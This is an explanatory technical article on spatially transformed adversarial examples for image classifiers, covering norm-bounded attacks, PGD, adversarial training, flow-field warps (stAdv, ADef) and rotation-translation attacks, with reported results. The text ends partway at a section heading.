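# Spatially transformed adversarial examples and the non-robust feature account

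## Adversarial examples, norm balls and small warps

A spatially transformed adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels because someone has slightly bent, rotated or shifted it, without editing individual pixels. The classifier labelled the original correctly, and people still see the same dog or handwritten digit in the altered version. Research on adversarial examples in neural networks goes back to 2013, and most of it deals with small changes to pixel values, spread over the picture like faint noise. Even a barely visible movement of the picture's contents can count as a very large change by the usual measures.

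### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of thumbnail photographs in ten categories such as cats, frogs and trucks, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 to get values between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness).

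Most current classifiers are neural networks, long formulas with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The network computes a probability for each category and labels the image with the most probable one. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts θ until the average loss over many labelled images is low.

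That adjustment uses the gradient, a list of slopes that each measure how fast the loss rises when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. During training, the slopes are computed for the parameters, and the training program changes θ by a small step to lower the loss. An attacker who knows the network can instead hold θ fixed, compute a slope for each of the 3,072 values in the image, and change the image to raise the loss.

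### From visual similarity to a norm ball

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) call an image x′ an adversarial example for a classifier C and an image x if C gives x′ a different label from x and x′ is visually similar to x. Anyone can check the labels by running the classifier, but visual similarity has no precise definition. A rigorous one would need a formal account of human perception, which nobody has. Most papers therefore use a distance instead, and treat x′ as similar to x when the distance between them is at most some small number ε.

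The distance is usually an Lp norm of the difference between the two images:

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \left(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Altering all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both norms, so it is the larger change under L∞ and the smaller one under L2.

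The perturbation set Δ(x) is the set of changes that an attacker may make to x. When it contains every change δ to the pixel values with a norm of at most ε, it is a norm ball. An L2 ball is round, while an L∞ ball is a cube because each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget is ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, as set by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, write this budget as 8/255 and use 0.25 or 0.5 for L2 attacks on the same images. Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3 per pixel for MNIST, whose digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under much heavier noise.

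### PGD and adversarial training

A norm-bounded attack searches the norm ball for an image with a high loss. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then raises each pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, this step reduced the accuracy of an undefended MNIST classifier from 99.2% on unchanged digits to 6.4%.

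Projected gradient descent, or PGD, breaks the step into several smaller ones and corrects the course after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. For an L2 ball, the attack divides the gradient by its length, and the projection pulls the whole image back towards x. In the CIFAR-10 training runs of Mądry and colleagues, PGD starts from a random point in the ball and takes seven steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. The steps total 14, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it.

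PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different peaks of very similar height, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. This is good evidence but, as they acknowledge, not a proof, because there could still be an isolated higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach.

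Adversarial training uses such an attack as part of the training itself. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut because it shows that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the maximum loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

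Their best CIFAR-10 network had a natural accuracy (its accuracy on unchanged test images) of 87.3%, and an accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached a natural accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training, so the protection lowered natural accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

The min-max formula puts no restriction on the set Δ(x), so it can describe warps as well as noise. Subtracting the original image from the warped one gives a δ. But a low adversarial loss protects only against changes in the chosen set. Mądry and colleagues chose an L∞ ball, and remarked that more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for future research.

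### Why a small warp leaves the ball

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, start from the observation that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large L2 distance from the original, although nobody would notice the difference.

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a sharp edge between black and white. If its contents move right by 0.3 pixel while the pixel grid stays fixed, each new value has to come from a point between two old pixels. Xiao and colleagues compute these values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in which nearer pixels weigh more. Along a single row only two neighbours matter, and the new value is 0.7 times the old value at that position plus 0.3 times the old value of the pixel to its left. The row becomes 0, 0, 0.7, 1 (assuming that black continues beyond the left end).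 The shift of 0.3 pixel has changed one pixel, at the edge, by 0.3, or about 77/255, which is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

For shifts of up to one pixel, the change at an isolated edge is the size of the shift multiplied by the contrast across the edge. An edge between pure black and pure white can move by only about 0.03 pixel before the image leaves the 8/255 ball. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so shifting a single sharp edge anywhere in the picture can take the image outside the ball, even though edges in photographs are usually softer and shifting a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing. The larger MNIST budget of 0.3 is just enough for the shift in this example, but a half-pixel shift would exceed it.

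Shifting an image by one pixel can produce the largest possible L2 distance between two images. An example is a 28 by 28 image of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel and the column that falls off one side comes back in on the other, a person would still see the same striped pattern. But every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so all 784 values change by 1 and the L2 distance is √784 = 28. This is the maximum for images of this size, because no value can change by more than 1. The shifted stripes are as far from the original as an all-white image is from an all-black one, while a plain mid-grey image is only half as far from the original, at 14.

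Stripes are an extreme case, but ordinary photographs behave similarly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted until a classifier mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The transformations changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a maximum of 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. The corners of the 8/255 cube are only 1.74 from its centre in L2 distance, so these images were about nine times as far from the originals as any image a standard norm-bounded attack could reach.

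Closeness in a norm is thus sufficient for visual similarity when ε is small, but not necessary. Engstrom and colleagues note that the usual convention relies on images very close in a norm looking alike, but that a slightly rotated or translated image can also look like the original while being far from it in the norm.

ε must be small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier and any person. Much smaller changes can also mislead people. Sharif and colleagues asked separate groups of people to label CIFAR-10 images. Participants were right 91% of the time on unaltered images, but 36% of the time on images altered within an L∞ distance of 0.1 and designed to mislead people as well as the network. That distance is about three times the usual limit of 8/255. In a second study,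 which used an L2 distance of 6, the corresponding figures were 93% and 57%. Sharif and colleagues conclude that closeness at the thresholds they tested is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, but allow that lower thresholds might make it sufficient. They did not test 8/255.

A spatial attack, meaning any attack that moves image content instead of changing pixel values directly, can therefore find adversarial examples in a region that norm-bounded attacks never search and norm-bounded adversarial training never covers. It may succeed there for the same reason that norm-bounded attacks succeed inside the ball, or for a different one. One view, which extends the account of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that warps, like pixel noise, exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label on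 ordinary images but that a small permitted change can make misleading. Another view, which draws on experiments by Wang and Horne and by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, is that warps expose a missing invariance, because training never taught the classifier that an object keeps its label when it moves a little. On a third view, supported by Engstrom and colleagues and by *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), the main lesson is that robustness inside a norm ball is too narrow a goal.

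## How smooth pixel-by-pixel warps fool a classifier

Xiao and colleagues find adversarial examples outside the norm ball by searching over pixel movements instead of pixel values. Their attack, stAdv (January 2018), gives every pixel its own small displacement and adjusts all the displacements together until the classifier outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. Like PGD, it requires full access to the network.

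### From a flow field to a warped image

Each pixel i of the output image has a flow vector f_i = (Δu, Δv), where u counts columns and v counts rows. The vector points from the pixel's position in the output to the place in the original image that supplies its value. Together these vectors form the flow field f. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its flow field contains 2,048 numbers. PGD can change 3,072 numbers because it treats each pixel's three colour values separately, while a flow vector moves all three together.

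The vectors point from output to input, so every output pixel receives exactly one value. Moving the input pixels to new positions instead would leave some output positions empty and give others several values.

The source point (u, v) usually lies between pixels, so stAdv mixes the four pixels around it, written N(u, v), by bilinear interpolation:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x^{(q)}\,\bigl(1 - |u - u^{(q)}|\bigr)\bigl(1 - |v - v^{(q)}|\bigr)$$

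Suppose the output pixel in column 10 and row 20 has the flow vector (0.3, −0.6). Its source point is (10.3, 19.4). The pixel at (10, 19) gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the one at (11, 19) gets 0.18, the one at (10, 20) gets 0.28, and the one at (11, 20) gets 0.12. If their values are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 in that order, the new value is 0.426. The old value was 0.3, so the pixel has changed by 0.126, or about 32/255.

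A weighted average stays within the range of its inputs, so the result is always a valid image. The formula is also differentiable with respect to Δu and Δv (except where the source point crosses a pixel centre), so an attacker can compute how the classifier's output changes with each displacement.

Warping an image by fractions of a pixel also blurs it locally, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. For example, shifting black and white stripes one pixel wide by half a pixel averages each black pixel with a white one, which turns the whole pattern grey.

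### The two losses

stAdv looks for the flow field that minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x, f) + \tau\, \mathcal{L}_{flow}(f)$$

The first term measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label t. It uses the logits g, the raw scores that a network computes for each category before converting them to probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x, f) = \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} g(x_{\text{adv}})_i - g(x_{\text{adv}})_t,\; \kappa\Bigr)$$

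If a warped zero has a logit of 9 for "0" and 4 for the target "2", and every other logit is below 9, the loss is 5. Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so the loss stops falling once the target's logit matches the highest of the others. After that, only the second term can decrease, and the attack tends to end close to the boundary between the two labels.

The second term penalizes differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

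$$\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{\bigl(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)}\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)}\bigr)^2}$$

Here p runs over all pixels and N(p) contains the pixels next to p. If p has the flow vector (0.3, −0.6) and a neighbour has (0.2, −0.5), the difference is (0.1, −0.1) and the pair contributes √0.02, or about 0.14. A neighbour with the opposite flow, (−0.3, 0.6), would contribute about 1.34.

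The weight τ sets how much L_flow counts relative to the logit gap. At τ = 0.05, the value in the main experiments, an increase of 20 in L_flow adds as much to the total loss as one extra point of logit gap. The solver is L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the gradient changes, which lets it pick better directions than the gradient alone would give. A line search then shortens each step until the total loss falls enough.

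### What the smoothness penalty leaves free

If every pixel has the same flow vector, every difference in L_flow is zero, so shifting the whole image adds no penalty, whether by half a pixel or by ten. The penalty limits only local distortion, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as minimizing the spatial transformation distance. Nothing in the objective caps the displacement. A uniform shift is kept small only because a larger one may not help to reach the target label.

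The penalty also allows abrupt jumps. Along a row of pixels, a rise in displacement from 0 to 1 adds the same penalty whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 0.1, because the penalty sums the sizes of the differences without squaring them. If the differences were squared, the penalty for the single jump would be ten times the penalty for the gradual rise.

How smooth the warps are depends on the images. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report the typical size of a displacement and the typical difference between neighbouring displacements, using the τ between 0.0005 and 0.05 that they found gave the least deformation. They do not state the unit, but the ratio of the two does not depend on it. If each pixel has four neighbours, its displacement differs from a neighbour's by about 8% of the typical displacement on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10, and 68% on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels.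 Independent random displacements would give about 141%. The warps therefore bend the digits almost as a whole, but are much more local in the larger photographs.

### Why the displacements gather at edges

For a small displacement, the change in a pixel follows from a first-order approximation, which replaces the image around a point p by its local slope:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(p) - x(p) = x(p + f_p) - x(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot f_p = \frac{\partial x}{\partial u}\Delta u + \frac{\partial x}{\partial v}\Delta v$$

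Here the gradient ∇x is the rate at which brightness changes across the picture, not the gradient of the loss. In the worked example above, brightness rises by 0.5 from the pixel to its right-hand neighbour and by 0.1 from the pixel above to the pixel itself. The approximation gives 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.09, while the exact change is 0.126. With a displacement one tenth as large, the approximation gives 0.009 and the exact change is 0.0094.

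The approximation extends the rule for isolated edges (shift times contrast) to two dimensions. Only the part of a displacement that runs across an edge affects the image, so moving pixels along a straight edge changes almost nothing.

The chain rule carries this over to the attack. The slope of the loss with respect to a displacement is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_p} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{\text{adv}}(p)}\, \nabla x(p + f_p)$$

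(For a colour image, add up these products across the colour channels.) The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel value, which PGD also uses. The second is the slope of the image. PGD can add the maximum allowed noise to a featureless sky, but a spatial attack has no effect there because shifting pixels within a uniform area doesn't change the image.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, derived the same product and built a faster attack directly on it. Let d be the classifier's score for some wrong label minus its score for the true label, a negative number as long as the classifier is right. Let D_p be the slope of d with respect to the displacement at p. ADef then computes

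$$f_p = -\frac{d}{\sum_q \|D_q\|^2}\, D_p$$

which is the smallest flow field, by the sum of squared displacements, that would bring the two scores level if the approximation were exact. ADef smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels, rescales it to keep the predicted effect, warps the image, and starts again from the warped image until the label changes. It can compare several wrong labels in each round and take the one that needs the smallest maximum displacement. Because D_p contains the image slope, the field is small wherever the image is flat, and Alaifari and colleagues conclude that it must concentrate on edges as long as the classifier's own gradient is moderate.

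When stAdv makes a classifier read a handwritten "0" as a "2", the displacements lie mostly on the digit's outline. When it makes a classifier mistake an aeroplane for a bird, they are largest near the aeroplane's edges. Xiao and colleagues read this as a sign that edges are important for misleading classifiers. A simpler explanation is that displacements away from edges have little effect on the pixels, whatever the classifier relies on. A photograph of a mountain bike among other objects is more informative, because nearly 90% of the flow falls on the bike even though the other objects also have edges. Edges alone therefore don't explain the concentration, and the classifier's sensitivity probably contributes to it.

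The shared factor ∂L/∂x also gives some reason to suspect that warps and pixel noise exploit the same weaknesses. For very small displacements, a warp is approximately additive noise restricted to a pattern set by the image's edges. This approximation breaks down at sharp edges as displacements approach a pixel, which weakens the argument. ADef needed between four and seven rounds on average, each with a new approximation, which suggests that a single linear step was usually not enough.

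### Success against undefended networks

Both attacks almost always fooled the ordinary networks of their time. The networks below had no defence and date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores are historical. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Attack | Images | Network | Natural accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | MNIST | Model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
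| stAdv | MNIST | Model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| stAdv | MNIST | Model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 98.84% |
| ADef | MNIST | MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% |
| ADef | MNIST | MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% |
| ADef | ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% |
| ADef | ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% |

The two attacks count success differently. For stAdv, the classifier must output the specific wrong label that the attacker chose, which is harder than causing any mistake, but the attack may move pixels any distance. ADef accepts any wrong label on MNIST and aims for the second most probable label on ImageNet, and it counts as successful only if no pixel moves by more than 3 pixels. Because stAdv has no such limit, its success rate near 100% means little until someone checks what the images look like,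 as the human study below does. The wide ResNet has almost a hundred times as many parameters as ResNet-32, but the success rate on it was less than one percentage point lower.

ADef's displacements were mostly far below its cap. The largest displacement in an image averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and about 0.6 pixels on ImageNet. Even so, pixel values changed by large amounts. On ImageNet the average L∞ distance was about 0.2, or roughly 50/255, whereas norm-bounded attacks on ImageNet commonly use a budget of 2/255.

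Alaifari and colleagues also tested how much the attack depends on fine detail in the flow field by smoothing the field over increasingly wide areas. Against Inception-v3, ADef succeeded on 99.12% of images with no smoothing, 95.91% with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 2 pixels, 86.66% at 4 pixels and 67.54% at 8. The average maximum displacement more than doubled over the same range, from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. The attack benefits from moving neighbouring pixels differently, but broad, gentle bends still fooled the network on about two-thirds of images. The decline may overstate the need for detail, because the 3-pixel cap stayed fixed and a broad bend of more than 3 pixels can still be hard to see in a large photograph.

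### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asked them to choose the more realistic image. The study collected 2,740 judgements on 600 generated images from 93 participants, who each completed at most 50 trials. Participants picked the warped image in 47.01% of trials, with a stated margin of 1.96 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected if the warps were perfectly realistic.

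That supports the claim that the two versions are almost indistinguishable, though probably not quite. With 2,740 independent judgements, the standard error would be about one percentage point, so a gap of three points is unlikely to be luck. (The judgements were not fully independent, because participants rated many pairs each and several people rated each image.)

The stAdv study asked participants about realism and did not have them name the object, so it does not directly test whether people would still give a warped image its original label. This hardly matters for a photograph of a jeep with slightly displaced edges, but it can matter for handwritten digits. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some of their deformed digits had begun to resemble the target, such as a "4" whose top had curved slightly towards a "9". The stAdv study used only photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with τ chosen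 for each attack to keep the deformation small. Its result does not automatically extend to the much smaller images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, where half a pixel is a larger fraction of the picture.

### A blur as a defence

If the warps depend on finely tuned pixel values, a slight blur might undo them. Xiao and colleagues blurred the warped images by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. The networks then labelled 59.00% to 79.71% of the MNIST images correctly, and 45.12% to 50.12% of the CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues give a corresponding figure of about 70% for the fast gradient sign method, and cite about 80% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change in pixel values that causes a misclassification.

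On CIFAR-10, warps therefore survived the blur more often than pixel noise did. The size of the difference is unclear, because the comparison mixes different experiments and omits the accuracy on photographs that were only blurred. A 3 by 3 average removes a lot of detail from an image 32 pixels wide, so the blur itself may have caused some of the remaining errors.

The blur failed as a defence once the attacker knew about it. Averaging is differentiable, so Xiao and colleagues added it to the network as an extra first layer and ran stAdv on the combination. The success rate returned to nearly 100%. The first test measures how fragile one particular set of warps is, while the second measures whether the blurred classifier has any fooling warps nearby, which is what matters for security.

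### Where the network looks

Xiao and colleagues used class activation mapping, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a label, to see how a warp affects the network internally. For the original mountain bike photograph, the map from an Inception-v3 network highlighted the bicycle. When warps made the network classify the photograph as "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat", the map highlighted other regions, which differed for each target label, even though the warps had mainly moved the bicycle.

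A second photograph showed a cinema with a tower. On the original, the map covered both the tower and the building. When the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini and Wagner attack, or stAdv changed the label to "missile", the map shrank to the tower. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the two pixel-value attacks failed and the map returned to the building, but the network still labeled stAdv's warped image a missile.

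The maps cannot establish whether the warp made the network use something in the tower image that really does look a bit like a missile. They show where the evidence for a label lies, but not whether it consists of an outline, a texture or a pattern that people would not recognize. The highlighted region can also move simply because the label changed, since the evidence for "goldfish" need not be in the same place as the evidence for "mountain bike". Two photographs also cannot show how often the same thing happens.

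### Later attacks with flow fields

Papers from 2026 still optimize displacement fields, usually with fewer parameters. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that recognize vehicles in radar images. They moved only nine control points and spread the movement over the image with a thin-plate spline, a formula for a smoothly bending sheet. They limited the central point more tightly than the eight around it because they suspected that these classifiers rely too heavily on the background. Averaged over eight networks, the warps succeeded on 78.62% of images and PGD on 72.95%. The limits on the two attacks are not directly comparable, so the gap is weak evidence about which is stronger in general. The warped images were further from the originals than PGD's by a measure based on squared pixel error, but closer by two measures meant to reflect structure and human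 perception.

An attacker can also find warps without gradients. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, imitated wrinkles in paper or cloth by shifting pixels in proportion to the slope of an artificial wrinkled surface. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, tried at most 350 settings per image. The attack lowered the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, by 32 to 54 percentage points on 300 photographs. This is weaker evidence about small warps than it looks, for two reasons. The method also darkens and brightens parts of the picture, so movement alone may not account for the drop, and an automated rating of visual naturalness fell from 3.65 to between 2.29 and 2.72, which suggests the changes were not small.

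*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses flow fields to train a segmentation model, which outlines objects instead of naming them. A second network generates bounded displacements that make the task harder for the model. Warping the image also moves the object's edges, so the method applies the same flow field to the true outline. A classifier's label doesn't need this correction because a slightly warped image of a dog still shows a dog.

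The assumption that the label stays the same does not hold for every optimized warp. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder et al., 2026) uses a targeted deformation attack to help plan facial feminization surgery. It deforms a three-dimensional skull scan until six classifiers assign it to the other sex, while penalizing the squared slopes and curvature of the displacement field. Two classifiers not used in the optimization also changed their predictions for every test scan. When the optimization used a single classifier, only about 71% of the predictions changed. Human observers also saw characteristics of the target sex in the deformed skulls, so these warps are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, although the procedure that produced them is much the same.

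## How rotations and translations fool a classifier

stAdv needs 2,048 numbers to describe a warp of a CIFAR-10 image. Turning and shifting the whole image takes only three: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues showed in December 2017 that these three numbers are enough to make ordinary classifiers fail on most images, and that an attacker can find them by trial and error. Their paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2019.

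### Measuring the smallest fooling transformation

Two earlier measurements asked how far someone has to transform an image before its label changes. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, needed a distance that could compare a rotation with a shift, since degrees and pixels don't add up. The L2 distance between the original and the transformed image is a poor choice. Once a thin object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further hardly changes the L2 distance. They used the geodesic distance instead: transform the image gradually, add up the small L2 distances between successive images, and take the shortest such path. The invariance score of a classifier f on an image I is then

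$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

where I_τ is the image after transformation τ, e is the transformation that changes nothing, d is the geodesic distance, and ‖I‖ is the L2 norm of the image. A higher score means that fooling the classifier takes a larger transformation.

Manitest searches a grid of transformation parameters, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. It starts from the original image, moves outwards in order of distance, and stops when the label first changes. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on a fixed mathematical transform had nearly the same test error (0.7% and 0.8%), but their scores for translations were 1.7 and 2.1. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't determine how robust a classifier is to translations. For a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the smallest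 combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changed the label was hardly visible on images with an average score or lower.

The computation Manitest needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces Manitest's grid with gradient steps. Its method, ManiFool, computes how the classifier's score depends on each pixel and keeps only the part of that gradient that a small transformation could produce. It applies this transformation and repeats until the label changes. With four parameters (two shifts, a rotation and a scale), ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per MNIST digit and Manitest took 29.5, while the two methods' average scores were almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25. With shifts alone, the methods were equally fast, but the transformations ManiFool found were about 9% larger.

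The extra speed let Kanbak and colleagues test large ImageNet networks. Within a family, deeper networks were more invariant, but depth was not the only factor, because an 18-layer ResNet scored lower than the shallower VGG-16.

### An attack with three parameters

Engstrom and colleagues turned the question around. They fixed a range of allowed transformations and counted how many images a classifier still labels correctly after the worst one. The attack moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to a new position (u′, v′):

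$$u' = \delta u + u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = \delta v + u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle and (δu, δv) the shift. With an angle of 30 degrees and a shift of 3 pixels along u, a pixel at (10, 0) ends up at (11.66, 5), a little over 5 pixels from where it started. Bilinear interpolation supplies the new values, as in stAdv, and black fills the parts of the frame that the picture no longer covers.

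The angle may be at most 30 degrees in either direction, and each shift at most about 10% of the image size. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. These transformations are much larger than the sub-pixel displacements typical of smooth warps on ImageNet, and a 30-degree rotation is plainly visible. They count as adversarial only in the sense that a person would still give the image the same label.

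Engstrom and colleagues searched this range in three ways:

- Gradient search starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the three parameters. Each step is 1% of the parameter's range.
- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 in all. The angles are 2 degrees apart.
- Worst-of-10 picks 10 random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

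Gradient search requires full access to the network, while the other two need only its outputs. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. The "one random try" column gives accuracy after a single random transformation of each image.

| Images | Natural accuracy | One random try | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
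| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, ten random guesses at a rotation and translation reduce the classifier's accuracy to 20.13%, while 200 steps of gradient search reduce it only to 62.69%. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient search lowers accuracy about as much as a single random guess.

A random transformation makes the CIFAR-10 network fail 39% of the time. If every image were equally vulnerable, only about 0.7% of images would survive ten independent random transformations. Since 20% survive, some images must be more vulnerable than others. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted failures over the whole grid. For most images, few transformations fool the network, but a significant fraction of images fail on at least a fifth of the grid.

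Rotations do more damage than shifts. On CIFAR-10, a grid of rotations alone reduces accuracy to 24.71%, and a grid of shifts alone reduces it to 66.17%. On MNIST, accuracy is 70.98% under rotations alone, 89.80% under shifts alone, and 26.02% under the two combined. At most 39% of the MNIST test digits fail under rotations alone or shifts alone, but 74% fail when the two can be combined, so at least about 35% fail only under a combination.

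### Why gradient search fails

PGD is reliable inside a norm ball because its runs end at local maxima with similar loss. For rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and a horizontal shift. The plots contain many local maxima, most of them low, and gradient ascent stops at the nearest one. The MNIST plots have fewer maxima, but large areas are flat, so the gradient there gives almost no direction.

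The angles that fool a network are also scattered. An ImageNet classifier may mislabel a photograph at one angle, label it correctly a few degrees further on, and then mislabel it again.

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few parameters is what makes the uneven landscape such an obstacle. The chain rule suggests one reason. For a small budget ε, the best L∞ perturbation raises the loss by approximately

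$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

because the attacker can move every pixel value in whichever direction increases the loss. All the terms are positive, so thousands of small gains add up. A small rotation by Δθ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d x_i}{d\theta}$$

Here the attacker controls only Δθ. Changes at some pixels raise the loss while changes at others lower it, so much of the effect can cancel. The approximation also holds only for small rotations. A 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of one side of a CIFAR-10 image by about eight pixels, and the slope of the image at the starting point is a poor guide to pixel values that far away.

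ManiFool's good results on MNIST seem to conflict with this, since it also follows gradients. But ManiFool can make the transformation as large as necessary, runs separately for several wrong labels, and adjusts its step size. A small gap in average distance also doesn't show how many images ManiFool would miss under a fixed limit. Engstrom and colleagues note that, given the loss landscape, it is unclear how close ManiFool gets to the result of an exhaustive search.

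### Why a grid is possible at all

A grid search over three parameters takes 775 evaluations of the network per image, which is easily practical. A grid search is infeasible in a norm ball. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise or fall by exactly ε, there would be 2^3072 combinations, a number with 925 digits. Smooth warps have the same problem, since a CIFAR-10 flow field with five horizontal and five vertical displacements per pixel has 25^1024 settings. An attacker has to use gradients or some other shortcut in these larger spaces, and nobody can check the result against every possible perturbation.

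For rotations and translations, the grid provides that check. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, gradient search alone gives an accuracy under attack of 62.69%, but the grid shows that the true figure is at most 2.80%. It may be lower still, because the network could also fail at angles between the grid points.

### Ruling out lost content

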